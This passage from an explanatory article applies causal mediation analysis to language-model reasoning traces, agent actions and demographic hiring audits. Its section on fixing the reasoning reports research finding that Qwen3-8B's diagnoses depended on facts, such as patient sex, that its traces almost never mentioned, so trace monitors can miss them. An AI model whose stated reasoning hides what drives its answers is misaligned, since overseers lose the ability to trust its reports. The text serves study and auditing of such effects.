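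If the prompt without the hint is group 0, this design corresponds to Y(0, M(1)) and the pure indirect effect. They correctly call it causal mediation analysis, but the result is probably larger than the average indirect effect because they chose only traces that had ended in the hinted answer. Estimating the direct effect would instead require placing a trace from the prompt without the hint after the prompt with the hint.

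### Fixing the reasoning up to the point of decision

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, measured a direct effect with part of the trace as the mediator. AI companies that read traces to detect misbehaviour can miss an influence that the trace doesn't mention. A trace might omit an influence because the model has already reached its answer and the trace is only a rationalisation. Bürger and colleagues therefore looked for cases in which the model could not have given the answer without reasoning.

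In one task, Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. For each fact, the researchers compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis with and without the sentence containing that fact. They kept cases in which the fact raised this rate by more than 8 percentage points and the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a reasoning trace. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent. The traces almost never included either fact as a reason.

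The test of the direct effect went as follows:

1. Generate a trace from the prompt without the fact.
2. Interrupt it at 20 evenly spaced points and make the model answer immediately.
3. Find the earliest point after which its most likely answer no longer changes.
4. Add the fact to the prompt, keep the trace up to that point, and measure how the probability of the correct answer changes.

The direct effect was about 7 per cent of the total effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine field. Measuring at the decision point answers the objection about stated conclusions well, because it leaves out whatever the model wrote after settling on a diagnosis. The effect was still small. The facts seem to influence the diagnosis by changing the reasoning as the model writes it, although the reasoning doesn't acknowledge them.

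"Direct effect" is the right label, and the effect is a natural direct effect because the trace comes from the prompt without the fact. However, the percentages aren't exact shares of the total effect, because the researchers measured the direct effect on an answer they forced early and the total effect on the answer after a complete trace.

When a network reads the same trace after a different prompt, its activations at the tokens of the trace can change, as *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) notes about its own experiments with fixed reasoning. Bürger and colleagues fixed the internal state of the trace as well as its text, so the new fact could influence only the step that produced the answer. The loan study fixed only the text, so its direct effect includes any influence of nationality on how the network processes the trace. The two studies therefore measure different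 direct effects, even apart from their different tasks.

A researcher can also report the effect along the whole trace. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) shows a model a reasoning trace in stages and records the probabilities of the possible answers at each stage. Doing this with the same trace under both the original and the changed prompt would give a direct effect at each stage.

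An AI agent's actions can be mediators in the same way. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) changes one step of a run and pins every later action to the one the agent originally took. It correctly calls the resulting effect a natural direct effect, with the original run as the reference. It then subtracts this from the total effect to get the mediated effect, which is the total indirect effect. In a test chain built so that half of one step's effect ran through later steps, the method recovered a mediated effect of 0.25 out of a total effect of 0.5. The result is harder to interpret if a pinned action makes no sense after the change, such as opening a file that the agent no longer created.

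### Audits that change only a name

The loan experiment is also an audit. Changing the applicant's nationality left their finances the same, so its effect on the recommendation is a direct effect when finances are the mediator. When the trace is the mediator, the same effect is the total effect, because the model could write a new trace after the change. Readers need to know which variable an audit held fixed to interpret its "direct effect".

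In a typical hiring audit, the researcher sends a model two copies of a résumé that differ only in the applicant's name. As in the imagined audit of Berkeley's committees, this needs no assumption about hidden causes. The résumés determine which effect the average measures:

| Résumés in the audit | What the average gap estimates |
|---|---|
| real ones from group 0 | natural direct effect |
| real ones from group 1 | total direct effect |
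| real ones from both groups | average of the two, weighted by group size |
| invented ones | average of controlled direct effects at the invented qualifications |

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tests each model on 24,024 pairs of résumés and defines the callback gap as the model's rate of positive decisions for White applicants minus its rate for Black applicants. Because the résumés are matched, this gap is an average of controlled direct effects over the qualifications in the test set. It would be a natural direct effect only if those qualifications were distributed as they are among one group's real applicants.

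Because the résumés come in pairs, an auditor can also count the pairs in which the decision changes. Suppose that in 24,024 pairs a model accepted only the White applicant 300 times and only the Black applicant 280 times. The callback gap would be 0.08 percentage points, but the name would have changed the decision in 2.4 per cent of pairs. The callback gap measures a group's average disadvantage, while the share of changed decisions is closer to the courts' but-for test, provided the model doesn't choose its answers at random. If it does, some pairs will differ by chance, and the auditor can see how many by sending the same résumé twice.

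An audit can also find no gap because the model doesn't detect the cue. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) changed signs of race and gender in application files for a teaching job, then separately asked the model to identify each applicant's race and gender. When the model gave an answer, it closely matched the intended race or gender. The study built its files from real applications and estimated the gaps with a linear regression of the model's rating on race and gender, which gives a direct effect averaged over the qualifications of the whole pool.

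An audit's result can depend on the wording of the prompt, the type of cue and the form of the answer. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that such effects are about as large as demographic bias. A gap measured with a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about the model in general, however many résumés the auditor tests.

Macar and colleagues estimated how much of a name's effect runs through the trace. They gave Qwen3-8B résumés for a mid-level IT job under names typical of Black and White women and men, and kept eight résumés on which its decisions varied. For each résumé, they fitted a regression that compared Black women with White men and included 16 mediators, each recording whether a certain type of sentence appeared in the trace. Sentences describing the applicant as overqualified were common and made rejection more likely. On average, the 16 types of sentence accounted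 for 77.5 per cent of the name's total effect.

This leaves 22.5 per cent as the direct effect, but the estimate is rough. The mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The mediators record whether a type of sentence appeared, not what it said, so any influence through wording or order counts as direct. The regression also relies on sentences the model happened to write, and something else in the trace may have influenced both those sentences and the decision. Keeping the trace written for a White man and changing only the name in the prompt, as the loan study did with nationality, would measure the direct effect without these assumptions.
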